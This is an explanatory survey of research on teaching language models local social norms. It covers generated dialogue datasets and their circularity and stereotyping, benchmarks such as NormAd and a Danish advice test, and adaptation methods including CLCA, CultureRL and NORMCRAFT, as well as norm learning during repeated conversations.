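The problem builds up from one norm list to the next. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write American norms as counterparts to Chinese ones. Hong and colleagues had a model turn South Korean answers to the World Values Survey into Korean subnorms, then adapted Li and colleagues' American and Chinese norms to match those subnorms. An American norm with no Chinese or Korean counterpart was unlikely to remain after both steps. The survey answers came from real people, but the model had to infer what conduct follows from them, as with preference triplets generated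 from surveys.

Native reviewers only partly solve this problem, because they can remove wrong norms from a model's list but may not notice missing ones. A developer could estimate how many are missing by asking native speakers to write down norms before they see the list. If they name 50 and the list contains 35 of these, it covers about 70 percent of the norms that people can readily name. It probably covers a smaller share of the norms that nobody thinks to name.

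Circularity also affects what researchers can learn from generated data. Hong and colleagues counted how speakers made up for a violation in their dialogues.

| Language | Most common repair | Share of dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| American English | Explain, apologise, offer to make up for it | 33% |
| Chinese | Apologise, explain, offer to make up for it | 29% |
| Korean | Show empathy, apologise, explain | 32% |

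They see these differences as culturally meaningful and as support for their method. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the dialogues, so the table shows how GPT-4.1 portrays Americans, Chinese people and Koreans apologising. These portrayals may be accurate, since the model was trained on many real apologies and some research on them. Testing this would require counting the same repairs in recorded conversations.

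Outside material can improve model-written dialogues only if it contains something the model hasn't already learned. Wikipedia passages and published lists of taboos probably add little, because models have most likely seen much of this text in pre-training. Norms that native speakers write from experience add more. For the Arabic dialogues, for example, people supplied the customs before a model drafted any conversations.

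The problem matters less when a strong model writes training dialogues for a weaker one. Dialogues written by GPT-5, for example, could plausibly do a lot to improve the small open models that often chose the wrong reply in those Arabic dialogues. The Korean result in *NormGenesis* fits this, because GPT-4.1 wrote dialogues that improved the smaller GPT-4o mini. But the gains can be small. After fine-tuning on 27,860 of the best simulated conversations from CultureConverse, Llama 3.1 8B's average score in English rose only from 3.03 to 3.10 out of 5, according to the same judge that had selected the conversations.

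Generated dialogues therefore help most with languages and customs that strong models already know well, where the shortage of data was least severe. ChatGPT's English dialogues got good ratings with little correction, GPT-4.1's Korean dialogues needed hand-revised examples, and most of the Minangkabau dialogues failed.

### When the typical becomes a stereotype

A model asked for a conversation in "a Chinese context" is likely to use whatever it most strongly associates with China. In *SocialDial*, ChatGPT explained that a son should not criticise his mother loudly in a restaurant because she would lose face. The explanation is plausible, but losing face is also the idea about Chinese manners that foreigners know best. If a large share of dialogues turn on it, a model trained on them could learn to explain every awkward moment that way, even when the cause is something else, such as tiredness.

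The design of *CultureConverse* adds two risks of this kind. First, its judge gives a dialogue a higher realism score if the scenario seems common in the user's group. Second, it applies hidden taboos to characters because of their group label. Some Malaysian Chinese families would happily hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month, but an assistant that helped them could lose points. Tan and colleagues warn against treating their labels as rules about real people, and they divided countries into 58 groups partly to avoid national averages. Smaller groups give more specific averages, but these still don't account for people who differ from them.

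Stereotypes can remain even when people help create the data. People compiled the lists in *SEADialogues*, but the published Indonesian example has a family visiting the "iconic" rice paddies of Ubud, a popular destination for foreign tourists. A trip to a grandmother's house might be more typical. None of these projects measured stereotyping directly, so its extent is unknown. A simple test would be to remove the names and places from generated dialogues and ask native speakers which ones still sound as if they come from their country, and why.

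### Variety and what raters can't see

Generated dialogues may also resemble each other more than human ones do. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) offers a measure of this from HealthDial, a set of 6,000 spoken conversations about health in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. GPT-4o wrote a whole conversation and then turned each of the user's lines into an instruction, such as what to ask about next. Native speakers improvised the line aloud from the instruction and corrected an automatic transcript. Each user turn therefore exists in a GPT-4o version and a human version with roughly the same purpose.

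In English, the human turns averaged 35.71 tokens (words or word-pieces), compared with 18.66 for the generated ones. People also used a much larger vocabulary, and the patterns were similar in the other three languages. Real speakers apparently add reasons, worries and details that GPT-4o leaves out. In a conversation about norms, these could include an excuse that softens a refusal or small talk before a request.

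The comparison is limited because people were speaking and GPT-4o was writing, and most people use more words when they speak. A longer text also contains more distinct words, even if the speaker's habits are no more varied. In the Chinese dialogues of *RENOVI*, however, ChatGPT's utterances were longer than the human ones, with an average length of 28.42 against 20.84, because people wrote concisely and ChatGPT explained everything. Length seems to depend mostly on the task and the instructions, so it is a poor measure of variety on its own.

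Other evidence suggests more directly that generated dialogues are less varied. *RENOVI* converted 200 human and 200 generated dialogues with similar scenarios into numbers representing their meaning. On a map of these numbers, the generated dialogues clustered more tightly than the human ones. Such a map can exaggerate or hide distances, but the pattern is consistent with the repeated nodding in GPT-4.1's Korean drafts.

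Human ratings seem to contradict this. Li and colleagues asked native speakers to write 20 dialogues in each language for comparison and had annotators rate both kinds from 1 to 5.

| Rating | English, generated | English, human | Chinese, generated | Chinese, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4.41 | 4.15 | 3.78 | 4.50 |
| Sounds like a native speaker | 4.78 | 4.95 | 3.78 | 4.60 |
| Coherent | 4.85 | 4.20 | 3.94 | 4.55 |
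| Interesting | 4.22 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 4.25 |

In English, the generated dialogues did better than the human-written ones on three of the four measures. But the human writers had the difficult job of following norms and situations that ChatGPT had developed, and they took an average of a little over an hour to write 20 dialogues, or a few minutes each. People writing down conversations they had actually had might have done better.

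The larger problem is that annotators rated each conversation separately, so their ratings could not reveal a lack of variety across the collection. A third of the American repair dialogues in *NormGenesis* give an explanation, a "sorry" and an offer to pay for the damage, in that order. Someone who reads only one of these dialogues will reasonably call it natural, without knowing how many others follow the same pattern.

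Raters also can't notice a norm that appears in none of the dialogues, and they can easily accept a stereotype because it is familiar. A high score for coherence may be a sign that a dialogue is unrealistic, since people who are embarrassed often hesitate, change the subject or leave a sentence unfinished. Such ratings can also reveal little about how useful dialogues are for training. In *SocialDial*, over 70 percent of the students who checked the dialogues agreed that the human and the generated ones were natural and coherent, but training on the generated ones alone gave far worse results.

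Each of the 36 average human ratings that Hong and colleagues publish for Korean and Chinese probably summarises only a handful of scores. They report sampling 100 dialogues of each type for human evaluation, but all 36 averages are multiples of one eighth, which would almost never happen with hundreds of scores per average. They also report a correlation of 0.93 between human and automatic scores in Korean. Much of that comes from the violation dialogues, which both humans and the model rated low because they are deliberately rude. Across the other 12 Korean averages, the correlation is only about 0.4.

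It would be better to check many dialogues at once. A developer could give native speakers 50 generated refusals and 50 recorded ones, and ask what they notice about each set. Counting how often the same excuse, gesture or order of steps recurs would take almost no effort and would reveal formulas that can't be detected by rating a single dialogue.

HealthDial also suggests a different way to divide the work between a model and native speakers. GPT-4o wrote outlines in English and translated them, and the speakers produced dialogues in their own words instead of correcting a model's. They earned $200 for 75 dialogues, or about $2.67 each, which is close to the price of a pair of revised Arabic dialogues. But because the model wrote the outlines, a Spanish speaker could choose how to word a question but had no say in whether it was one her family would ask. For data on social norms, native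 speakers would need to make that judgment too, and a model could then vary the roles and places in the scenes they describe.

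## Training a model to follow local norms

Developers can use data about local norms in ways that range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. Researchers report gains for all of these methods, but the gains are hard to compare because each project measured success differently, and some of the tests don't require the model to give a useful reply.

### Judging, answering surveys and giving advice

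NormAd (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can judge if conduct in a short story is acceptable. Depending on the version, the prompt names only the country, gives a general value or states the norm itself. In the story of the guest who passes the salt with her left hand, a model given only "India" must have learned the custom already, while a model given "pass food with your right hand" only has to apply it. A NormAd score therefore means little unless one knows which version the researchers used.

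Even the country version tests only whether a model can recognise a mistake. Each story also has a single correct answer, which makes it hard to capture norms that depend on circumstances. For example, people in Denmark generally avoid small talk on public transport, but it is acceptable when the train is late.

Other researchers put questions from the World Values Survey to a model and compare its answers with people's. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

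$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k}P_i(k)\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions, $P_i(k)$ is the share of the model's answers to question $i$ that are option $k$, and $Q_i(k)$ is the share of people who chose that option. A perfect match scores 0. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the model answers yes 90 percent of the time, $D$ is about 0.37. Unlike NormAd, this measure reflects disagreement within a country. But it measures values, so a model could match the Japanese survey answers on every question and still word a refusal rudely.

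Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) instead tested the advice that models give, in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' problems. In one dilemma, a listener's boyfriend kept going for walks with his former girlfriend and told the listener only when she asked. Each model received the dilemma in Danish with a question such as "What should I do?" and no sign that this was a test.

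Language models then split the panel's discussion and the tested model's answer into separate solutions and noted whether the speaker recommended each one or advised against it. Two solutions match if they involve the same actions in the same order, the same people and the same conditions. Suppose the model proposes $n_m$ solutions and the panel $n_p$. If they agree on $a$ matched solutions and take opposite sides on $c$, the two scores are

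$$\text{stated agreement}=\frac{a}{n_m+n_p},\qquad \text{explicit agreement}=\frac{a}{a+c}$$

The average of the two was 0.568 for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. It was 0.522 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.521 for GPT-5, 0.516 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.484 for Odin Large, from a Danish company. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that smaller open models, particularly Mistral Small, agreed more with the panel than larger models did. But only Mistral Small clearly did, because Gemma, GPT-5 and Gemini were statistically tied. Odin's last place also suggests that a locally developed model won't necessarily follow local norms.

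Part of Mistral Small's lead may come from its shorter answers. The panel discussed about eight solutions per dilemma. A model that offers six solutions and matches four of the panel's gets a stated agreement of 4/14, or 0.29. A model that offers 16 and matches five gets 5/24, or 0.21, although it agrees with more of the panel's advice. Mistral Small's vaguer wording, such as "you could consider", may also match more easily than detailed instructions. However, its frequent use of words like "should" led the researchers to suspect that it offers more solutions than the others, so the explanation is uncertain.

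The average score also cannot exceed 0.75 if each solution has only one match, because even two identical lists of eight solutions produce only eight matches out of 16. The panel is an imperfect standard too, since the guests are often celebrities or politicians, who may avoid unpopular advice on air, and the producers may favour entertaining dilemmas. The researchers had people check the separate steps but did not test whether Danes prefer advice with a higher final score. Even so, this test comes closest to what users need, because the model has to work out which norms matter before it can give good advice.

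### Putting the norm in the prompt

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to add information to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. The added information can be the name of a country, or norms relevant to each question that software retrieves from a collection.

One such collection is CultureBank, which Shi, Li and colleagues published in 2024. It contains descriptions of cultural practices drawn from TikTok and Reddit, each with a question someone might ask an AI assistant. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept only the records with questions about how people behave towards each other, and dropped those that mainly concerned facts, logistics or shopping. This left 1,885 of about 20,700 records, or roughly 9 percent. The figure is rough because Claude models made the selection and no person checked it. Still, a developer who needs norms for conversation would probably find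 far fewer in CultureBank than its size suggests.

Retrieved text can make a model worse at some tasks. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with prompts that contained a country's typical answers to similar survey questions. These prompts raised the agreement between Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, and the countries' survey answers from 72.5 to 75.1 out of 100, averaged over nine countries. But they lowered the model's score for detecting offensive language, hate speech and bias in nine languages from 41.2 to 31.6. The researchers think the survey answers in the prompts gave the model conflicting cues.

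Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with norms when they added the three most similar statements from a collection to each question they gave Qwen3.5 4B. On SafeWorld, a set of questions that each have a reference norm, the share of answers that mentioned the norm fell from 52.4 percent to 50.9 or 49.1 percent, depending on the search method. On the CultureBank questions, it fell from 81.3 percent to 45.3 or 50.1 percent.

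These results are weak evidence against retrieval in general. The collection had only 2,016 statements for 124 countries and regions, or about 16 each, so the closest match must often have described the wrong country or situation. The models in *The Culture Within* nearly always followed a norm when the prompt stated the right one. It is harder to get that norm into the collection and then find it, so the shortage of data limits retrieval too.

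### Learning from simulated conversations

A developer can also change the model itself. Cohere did this with cultural labels, the *PLURAL* researchers used DPO on survey-derived pairs, and Guo and colleagues used the native speakers' rankings in CARE. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* describes CLCA, which trains a model on conversations that a larger model simulated. CLCA draws on research into how people learn a culture through imitation and instruction.

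GPT-4 first adapted existing scenes to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. It gave the characters local names and changed the setting, for example from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. The researchers also generated new scenes from collections of written norms. Llama 3.1 70B then played both characters. Each character knew the setting and the other's basic details, and had a private goal, such as making sure that a research project served the university's priorities. The prompt described the culture in broad terms such as "highly hierarchical", based on two academic scales of national values.

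Next, GPT-4 rated every conversation for quality and cultural fit, then criticised its own ratings and stated its confidence. The researchers discarded conversations it confidently judged to be bad. They had generated two conversations for each of 1,056 scenes and kept 509 conversations, or about a quarter. They kept 37 percent of those for the United Kingdom but only 17 percent of those for Japan.

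A model also wrote the intention behind each turn. Smaller models then learned from this material both to produce each character's lines and to state the intentions. To test them, the researchers gave each model the personal details of 1,000 survey respondents per country and had it answer 44 questions as each person. The table shows the results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Divergence from the survey (lower is better) | Answers that matched the respondent's |
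|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 → 0.511 | 31.6% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 → 0.552 | 32.1% → 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 → 0.603 | 32.7% → 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 → 0.488 | 44.1% → 43.4% |

Six of the seven models moved closer to the survey, though some only slightly. Qwen2.5 7B got a little worse, but even without training it was closer than any other model after training. On this test, a developer using Llama would have gained more from switching to Qwen than from CLCA.

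The experiments are good evidence that social content matters. Training Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics lowered the divergence only to 0.582 at best, and training it on conversations about cultural facts did not lower it at all. Filtering also helped, since unfiltered conversations lowered the divergence only to 0.564.

It is less clear that Llama learned about each culture separately. Its answers improved most for Germany, which had 85 conversations, and least for China, which had 107. Training on one country's conversations and testing on another's would show how much of the gain is general. A survey also can't show whether the model now converses more appropriately, although it was trained on conversations.

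### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zhao and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers but needs a way to score the model's own answers.

The researchers took their norms from the World Values Survey. They selected 62 questions on which prevailing opinion differed between countries and that GPT-4o classified as relevant to cultural themes. Software sorted these into eight groups, such as religion, gender roles and work. For each country, the most common answer to each question became a statement. One statement for Turkey, for example, is that people agree work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. The researchers call these statements norms, but most express values.

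During training, the model receives a question and writes several answers. Software finds the group of statements closest in meaning to the question and skips questions that are far from all eight. GPT-4o mini then compares each answer with the country's statements in that group and gives a reward $r$. The training method turns the rewards into an advantage $A_i$, which shows how each answer compares with the others in its set:

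$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{supports at least one statement and contradicts none}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{is unrelated or evasive}\\ -1 & \text{contradicts any statement}\end{cases}\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers receive +1, +1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes the two supportive answers more likely and the other two less likely, including the one that took no side. If all four answers receive +1, the model learns nothing from them.

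Zhao and colleagues used 500 questions per country and trained Qwen2.5 3B on all nine countries together. Its average survey agreement rose from 72.5 to 82.8, compared with 79.5 for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this gain was predictable, since the reward and the test came from the same survey. They also had GPT-4o compare free-form answers, and it picked the CultureRL answers for most countries. This test was not independent of the survey either, because GPT-4o was given the country's survey statements as its standard.

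The content moderation test is more informative because it doesn't use the survey. The average score rose from 41.2 to 48.2, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 42.1. Some of what the model learned seems to have carried over to judging offensive text, but unevenly. Over 40 percent of the total improvement came from the Chinese tests, where the score rose from 34.8 to 61.9.

The reward, which relied on GPT-4o mini's judgments, was often wrong. The researchers labelled 101 answers by hand, and the model agreed with them 81 percent of the time. They checked only the Chinese statements, so its reliability for Iraq or Bangladesh is unknown.

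### A second model that states the norm

Zhang and colleagues use two models in NORMCRAFT. The norm generator reads the user's question and writes up to three norms that apply. The responder then uses the question and these norms to write the answer. Only the generator needs training, so one generator can supply norms to many responders.

The training data began as written norms, mostly from NormAd and a similar collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into three kinds of scenes. In a neutral scene nobody has acted yet, in an adherence scene someone follows the norm, and in a violation scene someone breaks it. The generator has to output the same norm for all three, which should stop it from treating whatever people do in a scene as the local custom.

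The final set has 340 neutral, 340 adherence and 610 violation scenes, based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For 521 of the violation scenes, the generator also learns to explain how the behaviour conflicts with the norm. Training Qwen3.5 9B on this set took 37 minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows how the method applies to one norm. The neutral scene and the generator's text come from a published training example. The other rows show how the remaining steps would probably apply to the same norm.

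| Step | Dinner in Iran |
|---|---|
| Neutral scene | The host offers more food, and the guest is deciding how to respond |
| Adherence scene | The guest politely declines, then accepts when the host offers again |
| Violation scene | The guest accepts the first offer |
| Text the generator learns to write | A guest should decline first and then accept, and a single refusal does not show what the guest finally wants |
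| A user's question | "My host in Shiraz wants to give me more rice. What do I say?" |
| Prompt for the responder | The question and the generator's norm, with a warning that the norm may be incomplete or wrong |
| Responder's answer | Thank your host and decline the first time, then accept if they insist |

The example also shows how an error could spread. The norm does not cover a guest who is really full. If the generator applied it to every offer in Iran, the responder might advise a chief executive to decline an employee's traditional drink, which could seem disrespectful according to the taarof study. The responder receives no measure of the generator's confidence, and the warning in the prompt may not stop it from relying on a norm that is plausible but wrong.

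For the main test, GPT-5.6 Luna listed the claims about norms in each answer to 483 SafeWorld questions and compared them with the reference norm. If answer $i$ contains $n_i$ such claims and $m_i$ of them match, then over $N$ answers

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(m_i>0),\qquad \text{faithfulness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{\max(n_i,1)}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An answer with four claims, one of which matches, counts fully towards coverage but contributes only 0.25 to faithfulness. Two people also scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system wrote them.

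| System (Qwen3.5 4B writes the answer) | Coverage, LLM judge | Faithfulness, LLM judge | Coverage, people | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52.4% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Responder fine-tuned on the same scenes | 58.8% | 39.1% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| Trained generator (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8% | 53.2% | 73.0% | 45.8% |

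NORMCRAFT beat the fine-tuned responder by 18.0 percentage points in coverage and 14.1 in faithfulness. An untrained copy of the generator with three examples in its prompt achieved 15.3 of the 18.0 points and 10.2 of the 14.1, so most of the gain did not depend on training. Human raters scored the untrained generator slightly higher than the trained one, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

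The comparison with the fine-tuned responder also has a more basic problem. For 407 of the 483 questions, the generator's instructions revealed that the behaviour in question violated a norm, while the fine-tuned responder saw only the user's question. A user asking for advice usually doesn't know that a norm is at stake, and without this hint the generator might help much less.

The results are still useful for a developer with a small model. The same trained generator improved coverage for all 14 responders tested, by 13.5 to 36.4 points, and smaller models in the Qwen family gained more than larger ones. Claude Opus 5.5, used as a generator with no special training, had higher coverage (84.3 percent) but not higher faithfulness (49.4 percent).

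Coverage and faithfulness also reward a model for talking about norms. If a user asks for a thank-you note to a Chinese superior and the model writes a suitably modest one without explaining the modesty, the note would score zero on both measures because it contains no claim about a norm.

### Data, cost and results side by side

The gains in the last table come from different tests and models, so their sizes cannot be compared. None of the studies published a price per culture, and the costs listed describe the work each method would require.

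| Method | Data needed | Cost of adding a culture | Measured gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name or retrieved text in the prompt | None, or a collection of norms or values | Nothing for a name; otherwise enough entries to cover users' questions | Survey agreement from 72.5 to 75.1 with retrieved values | Irrelevant text makes answers worse |
| CLCA | Scenes, conversations and intentions written by models | About 200 scenes, filtering and retraining | Divergence from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama 3.1 8B; none for Qwen2.5 7B | The model learns another model's picture of the culture |
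| CultureRL | Survey answers and 500 questions per country | A national survey if none exists, scoring of every answer and retraining | Survey agreement from 72.5 to 82.8, against 79.5 for fine-tuning | The most common opinion becomes the only rewarded one |
| NORMCRAFT | Written norms, about five per country on average, and model-written scenes | A few norms with scenes and a short retraining; a second model for every answer | 18.0 points in coverage and 14.1 in faithfulness over a fine-tuned responder | A wrong or overly broad norm passes into the answer |

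If a developer has access to a strong model, the sensible first step is to have it write down the relevant norms before answering. This costs little and accounts for most of NORMCRAFT's gain. Training makes more sense for a small model that must run without help from a larger one.

None of the four methods supplies the unwritten norms missing from the data, for which a developer still needs people from the culture.

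### When a country becomes a stereotype

Every method in the table can treat a country as if its people all agreed on social norms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated norms may reinforce stereotypes or present a common practice as an obligation. In one of their training examples, removing one's shoes before entering a home in Israel "is considered respectful", with no mention of which households expect it.

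The problem can be more serious when a user has a decision to make. One of the questions for CultureRL was whether a person who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answered yes and explained that family is very important in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned model acknowledged the conflict and listed things to consider. Zhao and colleagues present the first answer as better because it reflects the dominant Iraqi view that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. But the survey question about that duty did not concern estranged families. A user who had left a violent home and asked about her own situation would learn what most Iraqis think about parents in general.

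CultureRL's reward could make such answers more common. If 55 percent of a country agrees with a statement and 45 percent disagrees, an answer that takes the minority view always receives −1. In theory, the model would learn to express the majority view nearly every time. The trained model matched the overall spread of survey answers better than before, so any exaggeration of the majority view can't have outweighed the gains on average. It could still be large on questions where a country is closely divided.

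Simulated conversations can contain subtler stereotypes. In one of CLCA's scenes, a security guard in a Chinese shopping centre offers to walk a tourist to the restroom. The labelling model attributed this to the respect that Chinese culture requires towards an older person, though a helpful guard anywhere might do the same. It gave cultural reasons for 53 percent of turns in the Mexican conversations and 30 percent in the British ones. Mexicans may follow more culture-specific norms, but the model may also have taken British behaviour as the default and so labelled less of it as cultural.

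*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* points out that models mostly reflect Western values by default. Defenders of country-level adaptation can therefore argue that leaving out a country label often means applying someone else's norms. This is a good reason to consider where users live, but it doesn't show that one national answer is the best replacement for the default, especially when opinions within countries vary as widely as they did in the survey that preceded Community Alignment.

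Social norms may also be a safer target than values, because members of a group broadly share them. Native speakers in the taarof study usually gave the expected response, so a general statement about refusing food in Iran would be right fairly often. But many norms are specific to a region, religion or generation, and even people from the same country can disagree about them. When people evaluated CLCA's simulated conversations, one evaluator could find a conversation excellent while another saw it as something that could not happen in the culture.

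More detailed labels might also help. In CLCA's test, each model received a respondent's personal details as well as a country, but the best result after training was only 43 percent of answers correct. A person's age, sex and job narrow down what they might think but don't determine it, and data for each smaller group is even scarcer.

NORMCRAFT offers a more practical safeguard because it writes out its norms before the responder uses them, whereas the assumptions in CLCA and CultureRL are in the model's weights, where users can't see them. NORMCRAFT also instructs its generator not to infer anyone's ethnicity, religion or cultural expectations from their name or language. An application could show the norms to users, who could correct or reject them, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. But no users took part in the experiments, so it is unknown whether they would notice a wrong norm, particularly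 if they were asking because they didn't know the custom.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A guest in Shiraz who declines rice when her host would have been happy for her to accept at once probably loses a few seconds, but someone who pays for the care of a parent who abused them could lose much more. A developer could reasonably let a country's norms influence how a model words a greeting or a refusal, but require the model to ask about the user's circumstances before it gives advice on family, money or safety.

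## Learning local norms during conversation

Every method so far requires someone to write down, rank or act out a norm before the model is used. People who move to a new place mostly learn its norms by doing something, noticing that a colleague goes quiet or a host looks surprised, and behaving differently next time. If a model could learn this way, a developer would not need to collect every norm in advance.

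Stanczak and colleagues argue that nobody could collect every local norm. They compare training to a contract in which a developer offers a reward for certain behaviour. No contract can cover every possible situation. Contracts between people have gaps too, but shared norms fill many of them, which is why an employer does not need a clause against humming in meetings.

Researchers call the ability to find such norms normative competence. According to *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust what it does next. Working out the cause is often the hardest step. For example, a guest who sees her host's smile fade may not know whether the problem was her shoes, her joke or her second helping.

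### A local who doesn't explain

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested models' ability to learn local norms during conversation with 1,264 scenarios: 114 in China, 216 in France, 359 in Japan, 333 in New Zealand and 242 in Saudi Arabia. In each scenario, the model under test (the learner) tries to get something from a local person played by another language model. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote scenarios around norms from CultureBank and from CultureForest, a collection based on the Cultural Atlas website.

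The learner knows the setting, its own goal, and the local's name and relationship to it, but not the norms. The local knows the norms and must refuse the learner's request unless the learner has shown every one of them. The local must not explain the norms, hint at them or correct the learner, and can only react as an annoyed person might, by turning cold, changing the subject or declining.

Each conversation has at most four turns. A judge then compares the conversation with the list of norms and gives the learner a reputation score of 1 if it showed them all, 0 if it missed any and −1 if it broke any. The average score is the share of conversations that scored 1 minus the share that scored −1.

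Liu and colleagues tested six small open models with no help and with three kinds of help.

- **Situational reasoning.** Before each turn, the learner writes one sentence about its goal and the norms that might apply.
- **Memory updated each turn.** The learner notes what the local seems to believe, want and intend, and can look up the beliefs and wants in later conversations.
- **Memory updated each session.** After the conversation, the learner reviews the transcript and the change in its reputation, then writes down general norms for next time.

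### A freight contract in New Zealand

One scenario shows how the third method works. The learner's lines and notes below are illustrations, and the rest comes from Liu and colleagues.

The learner manages an orchard near Hastings, New Zealand, and wants a long-term freight and cold-storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director. Three norms apply: people should be direct about what they expect even if the meeting feels casual, they should appeal to common sense and make their intentions clear, and they should not try to improve the terms after both sides have agreed.

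Suppose the learner takes Stacey's banter to mean that details can wait. It jokes about the harvest and suggests sorting out the numbers later. Stacey has instructions to refuse anyone who is vague about core business, so she puts the learner off without saying she wanted figures. The judge gives a score of −1.

The learner then reviews the conversation. It is instructed to identify what happened, explain why it mattered, and then state a general rule that names the expectation it failed to meet. A good note would be "Give concrete figures early, however relaxed the conversation is." "Avoid jokes in business meetings" would explain the refusal just as well, but it would be wrong, because another norm in the collection encourages people to return a New Zealander's humour.

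When the learner meets Stacey again, software adds the learner's notes from this scenario and the most similar other scenario to the prompt. With the good note, the learner opens with tonnage, dates and costs. If it also follows the other two norms, Stacey agrees and the score is 1. In a later negotiation over a warehouse lease in Wellington, the software might retrieve the same note because the settings are similar, but it could just as easily retrieve the bad one.

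### What the memory added

The table shows reputation scores averaged over the five cultures. The scores for both kinds of memory cover the second and third times the learner met each scenario.

| Model | No help | Situational reasoning | Memory updated each turn | Memory updated each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
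| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Updating memory each session worked best for all six models. Updating it at every turn made both Llama models worse, perhaps because a single cool reply is hard to interpret. The gains were modest. Only the Gemma models ended with scores clearly above zero, and both Llama models still broke norms slightly more often than they fully met them.

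The learners went through the same 50 scenarios per culture three times. Most of the improvement came by the second round, and the third brought no consistent further gain. Since the software always retrieved the notes from the same scenario, a learner could improve by remembering what had annoyed that particular person.

New scenarios test whether the learner has learned a norm better than repeated ones do. The stored notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3 8B's by 0.06 on new scenarios, compared with 0.21 and 0.18 on repeated ones. Roughly half of Gemma's gain and a third of Qwen's carried over. Qwen gained nothing in the Saudi scenarios. The method also helped when the conversations were in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, raising Gemma's average score from 0.12 to 0.33 and Qwen's from −0.15 to −0.06.

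Gemma 4 31B played both the local and the judge. Two people reviewed 60 of its judgements and accepted 55. Another model checked 60 conversations that had scored 1 and found five in which the local had given a norm away. These errors are too few to explain the gains, though they make small differences between models less certain.

A more important limitation is that the learner sees whether its reputation score went up or down, and the judge bases that score on the correct list of norms. People in real conversations don't give scores, so the learner would have to decide whether Stacey refused because the learner was vague or because her trucks were full.

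### Recognising a norm and acting on it

Liu and colleagues also compared the learners' notes with the true norms using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. The notes were much closer to the true norms than random norms from the same culture were. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the smaller model's notes were about as close as the larger one's. Liu and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes infer norms about equally well, but larger ones act on them better.

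The Gemma results fit this, since the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller one 0.16. But the larger Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smaller one. The differences between countries are stronger evidence. Notes about China were among the most accurate, yet its scores were among the lowest. New Zealand had less accurate notes and the highest scores, perhaps because its norms of casual directness suit how the models already talk.

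However, two texts can be close in meaning and still lead to different behaviour. In one Japanese scenario, the true norm was that the host commonly gives a short welcome speech before business begins. The learner's note was to respect the host's pace and not rush into discussion. That is good advice, but a guest who followed it would not know to expect a speech. Some apparent failures to act on a norm may therefore happen because the learner's version of it was not precise enough.

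### Norms that no model has read about

The norms in these scenarios come from public collections, so the models may have seen them in pre-training. A cold reply could have led a model to recall a rule it had already learned. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by inventing 48 norms for a community of language models. One norm is to begin every message with "gramblix", another is to write "drendal" instead of "and", and others require a star symbol or fewer than 30 words. Some of these rules are common instructions, but no model could know in advance which one a community enforces.

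The community consists of two models that know the norm. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, joins them to answer 50 difficult exam questions. All three answer each question with their reasoning, then read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The newcomer benefits a lot from this exchange, but the others share their reasoning only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." At first the newcomer mostly watches the other two debate, and it takes part more often as the questions go on.

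The silent refusal is a harder test than Stacey's reaction because it contains no clue about the mistake. Online communities often treat newcomers similarly, and an offended user might close a chatbot's window without explanation.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had a record of its last ten debates, including examples of correct behaviour. With this memory alone, it answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using a Claude Sonnet model did not solve the problem.

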